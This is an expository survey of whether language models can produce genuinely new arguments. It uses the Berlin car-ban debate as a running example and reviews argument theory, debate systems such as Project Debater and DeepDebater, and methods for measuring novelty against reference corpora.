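# Can Language Models Produce New Arguments, or Only Recombine Familiar Ones?

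## What counts as a new argument

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. People use these programs to draft opinion essays, prepare for debates and talk through political questions, and in written conversation the strongest models now change minds more effectively than expert human persuaders do. This does not show whether their arguments are new or rearranged from ones people have made thousands of times. The question is older than the current chatbots. In *Argument Generation*, a 2022 set of lecture slides on how computers can write arguments, Wachsmuth listed "really new, not yet known arguments" among the possible benefits and put a question mark after it.

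Whether language models can produce new arguments depends on what "new" means. Any part of an argument can change while the others stay the same, and an argument can be new to some people but not to others.

### The parts of an argument

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, start from a common definition of an argument as a claim supported by reasons, though they note that theorists have never agreed on a single account. The claim is what a speaker wants others to accept, and the reasons are the premises. The warrant is the general rule that lets a person step from premise to claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out this scheme in 1958 with an example. Harry was born in Bermuda (the premise, which Toulmin called data), and a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject (the warrant), so Harry is presumably a British subject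 (the claim). Toulmin's full version also includes the statutes behind the warrant, the word "presumably" to limit the claim's strength, and the exception that would defeat the claim, which is that both of Harry's parents were aliens.

Speakers often leave out parts of their arguments. A person who says "the air on this street is filthy, so ban the cars" relies on an unspoken warrant, roughly that a city may restrict whatever makes its residents ill.

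*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) separates two levels of argument in whole essays. The main argument is the overall claim an essay defends, and a sub-argument is a single reason, piece of evidence, warrant or qualification that supports it. Two writers can both argue that a city should keep private cars out of its centre but share no sub-arguments, because one writes about lung health and the other about bus timetables.

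### How a language model works

Wachsmuth's slides define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words and illustrate it with a two-word vocabulary. "People" follows "fish" with probability 0.8 and "fish" follows "people" with probability 0.6, so a text that opens with "fish" continues "people fish" with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Today's models are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, and they take account of thousands of preceding words instead of one. Developers train such a network on an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers so that it gives higher probability to the words that really come next. People then compare alternative answers and pick the better one, developers train a second network (a reward model) to predict those choices, and they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. heise online's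 *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, describes work after the initial training as an increasing focus of efforts to improve what models can do. To use the model, a person writes a prompt, such as "give the case against banning cars from city centres", and the model continues from there.

A language model trained to predict human text can still write sentences no one has written before, because it gives some probability to every possible sequence of words. Many of the sentences a chatbot writes are new in this trivial sense. A model could therefore produce a new argument, though this alone doesn't make it likely to do so.

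### Five grades of newness

One example is the question of whether cities should ban cars from their centres. In Berlin, a citizens' campaign to force a referendum on the question failed in May 2026, having collected 140,000 of the 175,000 signatures it needed, according to The Berliner's *Car-free and ad-free campaigns fail*. The proposal would have let residents drive a private car inside the city's circular railway on at most twelve days a year. Tirmizi (2026), in *Here's what happens when cities kick out cars*, reports that the campaigners wanted cleaner air, less noise, and room for trees that cool the streets. Tirmizi also quotes an opponent, the spatial planning professor Oliver Lah, who thinks prohibition is the wrong tool and that cities should offer people something they want.

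The smallest change anyone could make to this debate is to reword an existing argument. Oliver Collmann, who speaks for the campaign, says that cars have about 75 to 80 percent of the available space in the city. Calling Berlin a car park with a city attached would be a better way to phrase the same argument.

A new fact changes an argument's premise but not its warrant. Oslo began a car-free programme in its centre in 2017, and a 2020 evaluation by the city authorities found 28 percent less traffic in the area. People who already argue that restrictions work can use this figure as new evidence, but their warrant stays the same. The figure can still settle the question for a listener who accepted the warrant but doubted the premise.

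A stock argument, one that recurs across many topics, can also be applied to a new case. For example, "a ban creates a black market" would become, in Berlin, the argument that if only permit holders may drive, people will forge, lend and sell permits. The pattern is old, but somebody has to notice that permits would be the scarce good. The campaign's lawyers seem to have noticed, because the draft law in the Senat von Berlin's *Antrag auf Einleitung des Volksbegehrens „Berlin autofrei“* (2025) requires a badge that is hard to forge and changes colour every year.

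A new combination joins known reasons and reaches a conclusion that none of them supports alone. Lah's worry is about consent. Paris has barred drivers from cutting through its central zone since the end of 2024 but has set no fines, and traffic in the zone still fell by about 6 percent in the first two months. Together, these points support the position that a city should pass the ban without fines at first and let residents judge the quieter streets before anyone is fined. Tirmizi's article includes both Lah's worry and the Paris example but doesn't draw this conclusion.

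The largest change brings in a new principle or premise, and with it a change in what counts as a reason. One way to argue about the Berlin proposal is to weigh a driver's freedom against other people's health. *Das Grundrecht auf Autofahren als Grenze demokratischer Stadtgestaltung*, a German legal commentary, does this and concedes that, on those terms, the city government's case against the proposal sounds plausible. Berlin's constitutional court instead held that basic rights give nobody a claim to keep a street open to a particular use, in its ruling of 25 June 2025, which the Senat von Berlin sent to the city's parliament. Road users have to accept what the city offers for as long as it offers it, so the objection that people have always driven there lost most of its legal force. The judges still tested the bill for proportionality and recognised a right to some minimum of public roads.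 Verfassungsblog's *Weg frei für „Berlin autofrei“* (2025) summed up the result as no "fundamental right to drive", with protection for special mobility needs.

These grades track how much of an argument changes. A bad new principle is worth less than a good new fact.

### New compared with what

The court's principle was probably new to most Berliners who read about the ruling, but lawyers already knew it. The judges called it settled case law and cited, among other decisions, a federal judgment of 25 June 1969, 56 years before their own. A rating of how new an argument is therefore means little unless it is clear what the argument is being compared with.

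The narrowest way to judge whether a conclusion is new is to compare it with the argument's own premises. In *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation* (Gurcke et al., 2021), annotators rated how new a conclusion was given its context. In one case, shown in Wachsmuth's slides, a student had written that public transport burns less fuel per passenger and so puts less exhaust into the air, and a model that had to supply the conclusion wrote that public transport would reduce air pollution. This conclusion barely goes beyond the premises, but one that went much further could still be something everybody has heard.

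An argument is new to the listener if they did not already know it, however many others have made it. An argument about car bans is therefore more likely to be new to a teenager, who may know only a couple, than to a traffic planner, who will know nearly all of them.

Kim and colleagues compare models' arguments with those of human participants in the same debate. One debate, from the *New York Times*, asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, and nine human writers answered. When the researchers asked models from five companies for deliberately varied essays, one model argued that the pursuit of sterility isolates people from one another, which none of the nine writers had argued. But nine short essays are a tiny fraction of what people have written about hygiene, and the same argument could already appear in many novels and magazine columns.

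The widest comparison is with all recorded discourse. An argument is new to the record if, as far as a search can show, it does not appear in earlier public discourse. People who ask whether models can produce arguments that nobody has made are asking about this kind of newness.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden, a philosopher who spent much of her career on whether machines could be creative (The Marginalian, 2025), defines creativity in *Creativity in a Nutshell* as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before "so far as we know". Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her idea is P-creative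 but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first.

That verdict depends on knowing what the girl has read. For a language model, it depends on knowing the training text, which most developers do not publish. P-creativity is therefore hard to establish for a model, because an old argument in its output could be either rediscovered or memorized.

Boden then describes three ways creative ideas arise. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an established style of thinking. Boden compares this to a driver turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. Transformational creativity changes the style itself, so people can think thoughts that the old style ruled out. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns this scheme into search procedures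 for language models. In its version, combinational reasoning changes the source material, exploratory reasoning changes the candidate solution under fixed rules, and transformational reasoning changes the rules themselves.

The Berlin examples fit Boden's categories reasonably well. The ban without fines is combinational. The black market in permits is exploratory, because it was already possible within a known pattern of argument. One could also call it an analogy, which Boden counts as combinational, so the line between the two categories is not sharp. The court's premise, when a lawyer first stated it, is the best candidate for a transformation.

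On this scheme, recombination is one way an idea can be new. Boden requires an intelligible link between the combined parts, which shaking marbles in a bag does not supply. Combinations without such a link are easy to produce. Wachsmuth describes a 2016 program by Bilu and Slonim that attached predicates from existing claims to new topics. Its top-ranked claims were coherent and relevant 93 percent of the time. The examples on Wachsmuth's slide are "Democratization contributes to stability" and "Nuclear weapons cause lung cancer". Neither is an argument yet, because neither includes a reason.

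Current models do supply links. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) gave 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra, pairs of unrelated things and asked for connections, analogies and blends, and for inventions based on the analogies and blends. For "blue whale" and "mattress", one model noted that both have a covering that hosts small creatures, barnacles and dust mites respectively, and that people vacuum mattresses. It proposed a drone that grooms whales. Nearly every model scored higher than the 75 human participants. However, one in five of the invented concepts reused properties that another model had invented for the same item. Inventing a whale-grooming drone also differs from finding a reason that would matter in a political dispute, which the experiment did not test.

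### What each side has to show

Most human arguments are recombinations too, so people who hold that models only recombine need a narrower thesis. They could show that the combinations models produce are already in the written record. Or they could show that people sometimes introduce new principles and models do not. That would require comparing models with human writers, because people rarely introduce new principles either.

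People who hold that models produce new arguments have to rule out the lower grades of novelty. Their example must still look new after paraphrasing, and it must be more than a stock argument with the topic swapped. Its premises must have an intelligible connection to its claim. A search far beyond the handful of essays that other participants wrote on the same question must also find no earlier version.

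*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) objects to using Boden's categories at all. It argues that they were developed around human creators, while AI may lack intentions and the capacity to surprise itself. It adds that communities of practice have to validate creative work, and that transformational creativity is rare and slow while AI output is fast and plentiful. Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) offers an answer to the point about inner life, holding that AI can model all three kinds of creativity and treating whether computers are "really" creative as a philosophical question with no clear answer. Whether an argument is in the record also does not depend on what its author felt. The point about speed is harder to answer, because a model that produces a million arguments will hit on some that are absent from the record through volume alone, and many of those will be absent because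 nobody thought them worth making.

### Why a search cannot prove newness

One earlier example proves that an argument is old, but failed searches can't prove that it is new. Written records omit most of what people have said aloud. A search in English would miss the Berlin ruling, which the court issued in German. A search can also miss the same argument when it shares no words with the query. If a writer left the warrant unstated, which Habernal and Gurevych say is usual in ordinary argument, the text has no sentence stating it for a search to find.

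An empty search still counts for something, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that the argument is somewhere in the record, and *s* the probability that the search finds it if it is there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the argument is absent is

(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *s*)).

Suppose, for illustration, that people have already made nine out of ten of the arguments a model produces, so *p* = 0.9. If a search that catches half of existing precedents finds none for an argument, the probability that none exists rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent. It rises to about 53 percent if the search catches 90 percent of precedents, and to about 92 percent if it catches 99 percent. It reaches 100 percent only if the search never misses. Researchers can estimate *s*, the share of precedents a search catches, by running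 the same search on arguments whose precedents they already know. For the argument about cleanliness and human connection, the reference corpus (the collection of earlier arguments used for comparison) consisted of nine essays, so *s* is close to zero and the probability that the argument is new to the record barely changes.

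## Stock arguments in human debate and in debating machines

Estimating how many of a model's arguments people have already made requires knowing how often people reuse arguments. Skilled speakers do so deliberately and have had manuals for it since antiquity.

### From Aristotle's places to argumentation schemes

For early Greek rhetoricians such as Protagoras and Gorgias, *topoi* ("places") were mostly finished formulas that a speaker could insert at a suitable moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, Aristotle made the topos more general, usually an instruction for deriving a conclusion of a certain form from premises of a certain form, so a single topos could yield arguments on many subjects. He compared teachers who made pupils learn ready-made samples to someone who claims to teach shoemaking but only hands out shoes.

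The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Variety of topoi in the Rhetoric* quotes the topos that if a quality is missing where it is more likely to exist, it is also missing where it is less likely. Aristotle's example is that if even the gods don't know everything, human beings hardly can. An opponent of the Berlin car ban could use the same pattern to argue that a city that can't keep cars off its bicycle lanes won't keep them out of its whole centre.

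Aristotle also advised speakers to start from opinions their audience already held, since listeners accept a conclusion once they see that it follows from their own beliefs.

Cicero, in *De Inventione*, distinguished arguments specific to one case from "common topics", which an advocate can use in many. Either side can use most of them. For example, one advocate can argue that the judges should believe witnesses, and the other that they should not. Cicero advised using such material sparingly, and considered an argument faulty if it would serve some other, weaker case just as well. His example, which any defendant could use, is the plea that a man without truth on his side would never have risked a trial.

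Modern theorists such as Douglas Walton have catalogued argumentation schemes, which are recurring patterns of inference. In an argument from expert opinion, for instance, a claim is plausible because an expert in the field asserts it. These schemes resemble the older topoi. Tindale (2007), in *Revisiting Aristotle's Topoi*, discusses the metaphor of a topos as a place where a speaker can look for the available means of persuasion.

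Almost every argument follows an old pattern of inference, even one that rests on a new principle. An argument that reuses a pattern can therefore still be new, and whether it reuses content matters more to its novelty.

### Thirty-seven classes of argument

Competitive debaters often have only minutes to prepare for a topic they know little about, without books or the internet. They rely on arguments they have refined in earlier debates, and call this arguing from "first principles". Bilu, Gera and colleagues tried to write these arguments down in *Argument Invention from First Principles* (2019).

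They define a class of principled arguments as a pair (*A*, *M*). *M* is a set of motions, which are the proposals that debaters argue over, and *A* is a set of arguments that a speaker could plausibly make on any motion in *M*. They write each motion as an action and a topic, so (ban, smoking) means "we should ban smoking". For simplicity, every *A* holds two short claims that take opposite sides. In the class on clean energy, one claim is that humanity needs clean energy to fight climate change, and the other is that ecological concerns strain the economy. Many people would accept both claims but disagree about which matters more.

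Two annotators looked at 100 motions and wrote about 60 classes of motions. For each class, they had to be able to state two opposing claims and think of at least three dissimilar motions that it covered. Two of the researchers then cut the list to 37. The annotators matched 92 of the 100 motions to at least one class, but they had written the classes with those motions in view, so they repeated the matching with 589 new motions. Of these, 85 percent matched at least one class. By the researchers' count, 87 percent of all 689 motions belong to at least one class, and the average motion belongs to about two.

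These matches show only that a debater could use an argument, so the researchers also examined 184 recorded speeches on motions that had a matching class. Crowd workers judged whether each speaker had made the class's claims explicitly, implicitly or not at all. Across 400 pairings of a speech with a claim on the speaker's own side, the workers found the claim in 66 percent, but it was explicit in only 5 percent.

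Three of the classes are so general that they inflate this figure. They cover claims that it is (or isn't) time for a change, that something needs repair (or abolition), and that something works (or fails). Almost any speech for a reform implies that change is worthwhile. Without these three classes, the share of claims found falls to 39 percent, and the share of speeches with at least one drops from 87 to 62 percent.

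The lower figures are a better guide to reuse, though they still consist mostly of implicit mentions. The workers marked claims from the opposing side as present only 5 percent of the time, so they were not finding claims everywhere. But the study did not measure how much of each speech was stock material, so a speaker who touched on a stock theme in one sentence counted the same as one who built a whole speech on it.

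### The black-market argument

Bilu and colleagues' main example is the black-market argument. Banning a product may push its sale into a black market, where the product becomes less safe, criminals get involved and people are easier to exploit. So it is better to keep the product legal and regulate it, even if society shouldn't encourage it. A debater can use this argument against a ban on pornography, or for legal organ sales, by changing a few nouns. This class of argument covers 35 of the motions.

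Bilu and colleagues mention polygamy and breastfeeding in public as bans where the black-market argument seems less appropriate. A mother who may not breastfeed in a park will feed her baby somewhere else, and no illegal trade will follow. Polygamous families might hide, but they have no product that could become less safe. The argument needs something that people trade, and the word "ban" in a motion doesn't guarantee that.

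Bilu and colleagues describe the use of a class as a loose syllogism. The stock claim is the major premise, a minor premise explains why the motion belongs to the class, and the conclusion is that the motion should stand. Anything new in such an argument is in the minor premise, as with the permits in Berlin. A program can match some motions to the right classes. On the half of the motions where the researchers' combined classifier was most confident, its top choice of class was right 86 percent of the time, or 75 percent without the three general classes.

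Debaters can also prepare their replies in advance. Orbach, Bilu and colleagues (2019), in *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal*, asked an experienced debater to write down claims that come up in many debates, with an answer to each. She did not see the motions they would use to test her work. After editing, the researchers had 55 pairs, which they compared with 200 speeches on 50 motions. Annotators found at least one of the claims in every speech. They found 41 percent of the claims that were relevant to a speech and on the speaker's side, again mostly implied. They judged the prepared answer a plausible reply in 87 percent of the 103 cases they checked.

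One failure involved the claim that goal-line technology in football would cause greater problems later. The prepared answer was that governments have obligations to their citizens in the present.

Speakers were predictable enough that a program could guess many of their claims without reading the speech. Orbach and colleagues scored programs by F1, which combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of speakers' actual claims that the program finds. A program that always guessed the most common claims scored 0.78, while one that compared the meaning of sentences scored 0.64. This result is partly due to how vague the most common claims are. Competitive debaters train to argue about unfamiliar topics, so these studies probably overstate how much people reuse arguments when they write about a subject they know well.

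### Project Debater

IBM's researchers used stock arguments and prepared replies in Project Debater, a system that debated people live, including the champion debater Harish Natarajan in 2019. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) explains how it put a speech together.

Before any debate, software split about 400 million newspaper articles into about 10 billion sentences and indexed them by their words and concepts (Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues, 2021, *Project Debater APIs*). Given a motion, the system retrieved sentences likely to contain a claim or evidence, ranked them with neural networks, and classified each as for or against. Researchers call this automatic extraction of arguments from text "argument mining".

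The system also had a store of texts that people had written or edited in advance and sorted into thematic classes. The store contained arguments, quotations, analogies and ways to frame a debate. A classifier picked the classes that matched the motion, and the system chose the texts closest to the topic.

For rebuttals, the system listed claims the opponent might make, taking them from the newspapers, the prepared store and an online debate site. It transcribed the opponent's speech, checked which listed claims appeared in it, and responded with opposing evidence or a prepared answer. A rule-based program then removed duplicates, grouped the remaining arguments by meaning, and fitted a varied selection into a template.

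In the speeches on 78 test motions, 41.8 percent of the content came from the newspapers, 27 percent from the prepared arguments and 17.6 percent from conventional canned text. The rest was rebuttal material. Crowd workers rated the system's opening speeches above those of every automatic alternative, including a version of the early language model GPT-2 trained further for the task, but somewhat below those of human experts.

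The system's weaker debates show how much it depended on published material. In a separate set of 36 motions, it produced an average of 1,496 words on the motions it handled best and 793 on those it handled worst, and the largest gap was in newspaper content. If few journalists had discussed a topic, the system had little material. On one motion, it matched the motion to the wrong classes and filled its speeches with irrelevant stock arguments.

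Project Debater could assemble a speech that nobody had given before, but because of how the system was built, nearly all of its individual arguments were old. The main exception was a stock claim applied to a new topic.

### Argument units as words

In *Computational Argumentation Synthesis as a Language Modeling Task*, El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2019) built a program that only recombined ready-made argument units, such as "longer durations of studies are costly". Their language model treated each unit as a word and a whole argument as a sentence of five units.

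Each of the ten debate positions had 20 sentences: four theses, four objections and twelve supporting points. In earlier work, 26 people had composed 260 short texts from these sentences. Each text used one thesis, one objection and three supporting points, and aimed either to argue logically or to appeal to emotion. For a single position, there are 4 × 4 × 220 = 3,520 ways to choose the sentences and 120 ways to order each choice, which gives 422,400 possible texts.

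The program learned from the human texts in three stages:

1. For selection, it sorted the units into six types by features such as emotional vocabulary, and learned which types tend to follow one another.
2. For arrangement, it learned the usual order of thesis, objection and support, and discarded candidates that did not follow it.
3. For phrasing, it scored the remaining candidates by how close in meaning their neighbouring units were, and kept the best.

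In the program's logical texts, 15 percent of neighbouring pairs of units also appeared in the same order in a human text, compared with 10 percent when the researchers combined units at random. For emotional texts the figures were 20 and 11.5 percent. No run of three units in the program's texts matched a human text. The test measures similarity to human texts, so an excellent order that no participant had used would also have scored zero.

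A more serious problem with the texts themselves is that a unit's meaning can change when it is moved. One argument against tuition fees includes the objection that it is unjust to make non-academics pay for other people's degrees through taxes. The next unit is "this would impede or prevent access to those who are financially weaker". In the list of units, "this" means tuition fees, but in its new position it seems to mean the taxes. The combination may be new, but it lacks the intelligible link that Boden requires.

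### Building a policy case with a language model

Language models can write such links. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepDebater, which takes part in American policy debate. In this school and college activity, one team proposes a plan and the other attacks it. Both teams present evidence on "cards", each with a long quotation from a published source, a citation, and a short tag stating what the quotation is meant to support.

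DeepDebater can search more than 3 million cards that students have used in tournaments. Several copies of a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, act as agents with different roles. They write a search query, retrieve cards by keyword, draft an argument and choose the best evidence, sometimes after going through hundreds of cards. A reviewing agent criticises the result, and the process repeats until the reviewer approves it or the agents reach a set limit.

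The system builds the case for a plan in a fixed order. It settles the plan's wording, then looks for evidence of the problem the plan addresses, the reason nobody is already solving that problem, and the plan's ability to solve it. It then adds advantages, each a chain of claims. For example, an advantage of the Berlin proposal might begin with a card showing that the city has too little shade in summer. A second card would show that the car ban frees up parking spaces, a third that trees planted there cool the streets, and a fourth that cooler streets prevent deaths in heatwaves. None of the four authors has to have connected car bans with heat deaths.

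For the opposing team, the agents look for harms the plan would cause and propose rival plans. They can also attack the philosophical assumptions behind the case or argue that the plan falls outside the topic. For each later speech, the model receives the transcript of the debate so far.

Five experienced debate coaches compared three of the system's advantages with three human-written ones, without knowing which were which. On average, they rated the system's advantages 4.32 out of 5 for quality and the human-written ones 3.65. The system also won 80 to 85 percent of 20 simulated debates against human-written cases, depending on which language model acted as judge. Three advantages are a small sample, and the coaches rated quality, factual accuracy and faithfulness to the evidence, but not whether the arguments were new.

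### Why the sources are harder to trace

Anyone with access to Project Debater's stores could look up where each of its arguments came from, but a language model has no such record. Training spreads each document's influence over billions of parameters that all the other documents also affect, and the model usually rewords what it has learned. A stock argument that appears in thousands of documents also has no single source.

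Roush and colleagues address part of this by requiring that every substantive claim be traceable to a card. In the heatwave example, the cards would show who found that trees cool streets, but not where the idea of connecting the four findings came from. The agents write a query before they see any cards, so the model may already have the argument and be searching for support. It might have learned the whole chain in training or assembled it during the debate, and the citations would look the same either way.

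Other recent systems also leave the writing to language models. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) presents Agent4Debate, in which separate agents search, analyse, write and review. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) compares Agent4Debate with a newer system, TreeDebater, and runs both on Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Switching models also changes the training text behind the arguments, even if the rest of the program stays the same.

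Researchers have to search for precedents of an argument that a language model wrote, whereas a sentence that Project Debater copied from a newspaper already has the newspaper as its precedent.

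## How arguments are extracted, compared and scored for novelty

To count the new arguments in a set of texts, researchers collect a reference corpus, extract the arguments from the texts, compare them with the corpus, and count those without a match. They overcount if the corpus lacks an old argument or the comparison misses it, and undercount if the comparison treats a new argument as a match for a merely similar one.

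### Reference corpora

Most collections of arguments come from debate websites. The *args.me corpus* holds 387,740 arguments, all but 48 of them from four such sites. About 87 percent are from Debate.org, where users argued one against one over several rounds. According to *PAKT* (2024), Debate.org closed in June 2022 after hosting 81,800 debates, and args.me includes only 28,045 of these. Ajjour, Wachsmuth and colleagues compiled the corpus by crawling the sites in mid-2019, so it has no later arguments. *Generating Informative Conclusions for Argumentative Texts* (2021) reports spam, sarcasm and personal attacks among the Debate.org entries, along with texts that make no sense without the earlier turns of the debate.

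Kialo is a tidier site. Each discussion starts from a thesis and grows into a tree as users attach claims for or against the thesis and each other's claims. *GraphNLI* (2022) describes a snapshot of 1,560 discussions from January 2020. Strict moderation means that nearly every entry is a self-contained claim with a reason, and most trees are fairly balanced between support and attack. But the entries are short. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, sampled 762 Kialo opinions, which averaged 14 words. Texts this short usually leave out the warrant, and without it a reader often can't tell whether two entries make the same argument.

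ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, contains more natural debate. A user posts an opinion, invites others to oppose it, and can give an award to the most convincing replies (*Argument from Old Man's View*, 2020). One widely used collection from the forum has 293,297 posts and comments by 34,911 people in 3,051 conversations (*The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents*, 2024). But Reddit users don't mark their claims and reasons, and Nie and colleagues note that sarcasm and ambiguity make these hard for annotators to label.

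IBM researchers paid people to write 30,000 arguments on 71 controversial topics, according to *Overview of the 2021 Key Point Analysis Shared Task* (2021). A smaller set, ArgKP, covers 28 of these topics and links the arguments to short summaries called key points. The writers worked under strict length limits, so the collection is a good record of the arguments people think of quickly, but not of those specialists have made.

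The corpora also cover specialist and global topics less well. *Topic Ontologies for Arguments* (2023) compared 2,117 topic labels from argument corpora with several lists of debatable topics. It matched 2,002 labels to topics on Debatepedia, a debate site that leans towards Western and easily approachable questions. Only 355 matched a detailed topic on a World Economic Forum list, whose topics require more expertise and matter to more of the world. A model's argument about sovereign debt could therefore look new because the corpus contains few arguments on the subject.

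School and college debaters cover some specialist subjects. *OpenDebateEvidence* (2024) collects over 3.5 million pieces of evidence, with their sources, from American debating between 2014 and 2022, but this is a small part of what people have published.

### Extracting the arguments

Kim and colleagues compared essays by people and models on the same debate questions. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to extract each essay's main argument and sub-arguments. One researcher checked the results for 30 essays and found that all 30 main arguments and all 134 sub-arguments were in the essays, and that the model had missed no substantive reason. This is encouraging, but someone checking a finished list may overlook arguments they would have found by making their own.

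The size of the extracted unit also affects how new a text looks. A whole essay is nearly always unique, while a bare claim such as "cars pollute" almost never is. Kim and colleagues chose single supporting claims of two to five sentences. Smaller units would also have required more comparisons, because *n* units form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 units and 19,900 for 200.

A program can also mistake one argument for two. Nie and colleagues asked models to count the distinct opinions in a paragraph that repeated some of them in different words, and the models tended to count too many.

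### Word overlap and text tracing

The oldest way to measure novelty is to check whether the same words appear elsewhere. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) turned this into a score, the Creativity Index, which is higher when a text is harder to piece together from snippets already on the web.

For a given minimum length *L*, a word in the text counts as unique if no run of *L* or more words that includes it occurs in the reference corpus. The share of unique words is the text's *L*-uniqueness. Take the ten-word sentence "If only residents may drive, people will forge the permits", and suppose that "if only residents may drive" is its longest run of words found in the corpus. At *L* = 5, the other five words are unique, so the *L*-uniqueness is 50 percent. At *L* = 6 it is 100 percent, because no run of six words has a match. The Creativity Index adds up these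 shares over a range of lengths.

Lu and colleagues used a corpus of 900 million web documents and removed any document that copied or quoted the human text they were scoring, because every famous speech would otherwise score zero. Professional writers and well-known speakers scored higher than the models, by 52 percent for novels, 31 percent for poems and 115 percent for speeches. Also counting close paraphrases as matches raised the gap for novels to 103 percent. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

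These models date from the time of ChatGPT and Llama 2. The method is harder to apply to later models, because developers train them on newer and private text outside the corpus, and a sentence copied from such text would look original. The human speeches were famous, so the results don't show how models compare with ordinary speakers.

The larger problem with applying the Creativity Index to arguments is that it measures wording. "Drivers without a badge will buy counterfeits" could score 100 percent, although it makes the same argument as the sentence about forged permits. A new argument stated in stock phrases could score low.

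Even for literary originality, unusual wording is a weak guide. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, had 26 professional writers rate expressions from *New Yorker* fiction and from model-written passages. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense on its own and fitted its context. Expressions with rarer wording were more likely to be creative, but about 91 percent of ratings in the quarter with the rarest wording did not meet that standard. For example, GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" had rare wording but didn't fit. A quarter of the creative expressions had more common wording than average.

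Tracing a text to the model's own training data solves the problem of the missing corpus. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all its training text. For the largest of these models, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The tool works in five steps:

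1. It finds the longest passages in the model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. The researchers sorted the data alphabetically from every starting position in advance, so the search works much like looking up a word in a dictionary.
2. It keeps the passages least likely to recur by chance, which are usually long and contain rare words.
3. It fetches up to ten training documents for each passage.
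4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by their relevance to the question and answer.

The process takes about four and a half seconds. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool traced "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model's output. Only a few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can't run such a search for the best-known commercial models.

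This tool also works poorly on reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code after renaming the variables. It did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, which often had nothing to rename. Beyond 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival on a measure of how high the true source ranks, because each new name broke up a matching passage. The test used code rather than arguments, but a model that restates an argument in its own words changes far more than a few names.

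Word matching finds few of the existing precedents for an argument, so its *s* in the Bayes formula for an empty search is low. A match is good evidence that the wording is old, but finding no match is very weak evidence that the argument is new.

### Embedding distance

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they have nothing in common. They then choose a threshold and count a text as new if its similarity to every earlier text is no higher than the threshold.

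Ai, Gong and colleagues (2024) applied this to news in *NOVASCORE*. They broke articles into single pieces of information and compared each with a bank of pieces from earlier articles. Comparing embeddings, with a similarity threshold of 0.6, matched human annotators' judgments on 83 percent of the pieces in 32 articles. A slower method, which retrieved up to five of the most similar earlier pieces and had GPT-4o decide whether they implied the new one, matched on 94 percent. On a score that gives equal weight to new and old information, the embedding method got 0.71 and the slower method got 0.84.

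Researchers choose the threshold by judgement. Ai and colleagues used 0.6 to compare pieces of news and 0.85 in another part of the same system. A researcher could get a higher novelty score just by raising the threshold.

The nearest text may also have little to do with the argument. Nie and colleagues used an embedding model to find the Reddit comment closest to each Kialo opinion, from some 1,500 to 1,800 comments per topic. Annotators rated 100 of these matches for relevance to the topic. The average was 3.31 out of 5, and some scored zero.

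Embeddings are likely to mislead in two ways when used to compare arguments. "Ban cars because exhaust harms lungs" and "ban cars because parking wastes land" may have similar embeddings because they share a subject and a claim, even though they give different reasons. Embeddings may also fail to match a stock argument across subjects. The argument that a ban creates a black market may look quite different in a text about alcohol and one about driving permits, so an embedding search could report the second as new even though only the application is new.

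### Key-point matching

Key points are short statements that each summarise many arguments. In *From Arguments to Key Points*, Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020) had a professional debater write key points for the 28 topics in ArgKP without seeing the arguments. For each side of a topic, the debater took ten minutes to list points, merged related ones, and kept up to seven that crowd workers seemed most likely to raise. This produced 378 key points. Eight annotators then read each argument and marked every key point it expressed, or "none".

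The researchers counted an argument as matching a key point if at least 60 percent of the annotators chose that key point for it. By this rule, 72.5 percent of the 6,568 arguments matched at least one key point, and 4.7 percent matched none. An expert could therefore predict most of the crowd's arguments, which fits the finding that debaters draw on a small stock of arguments.

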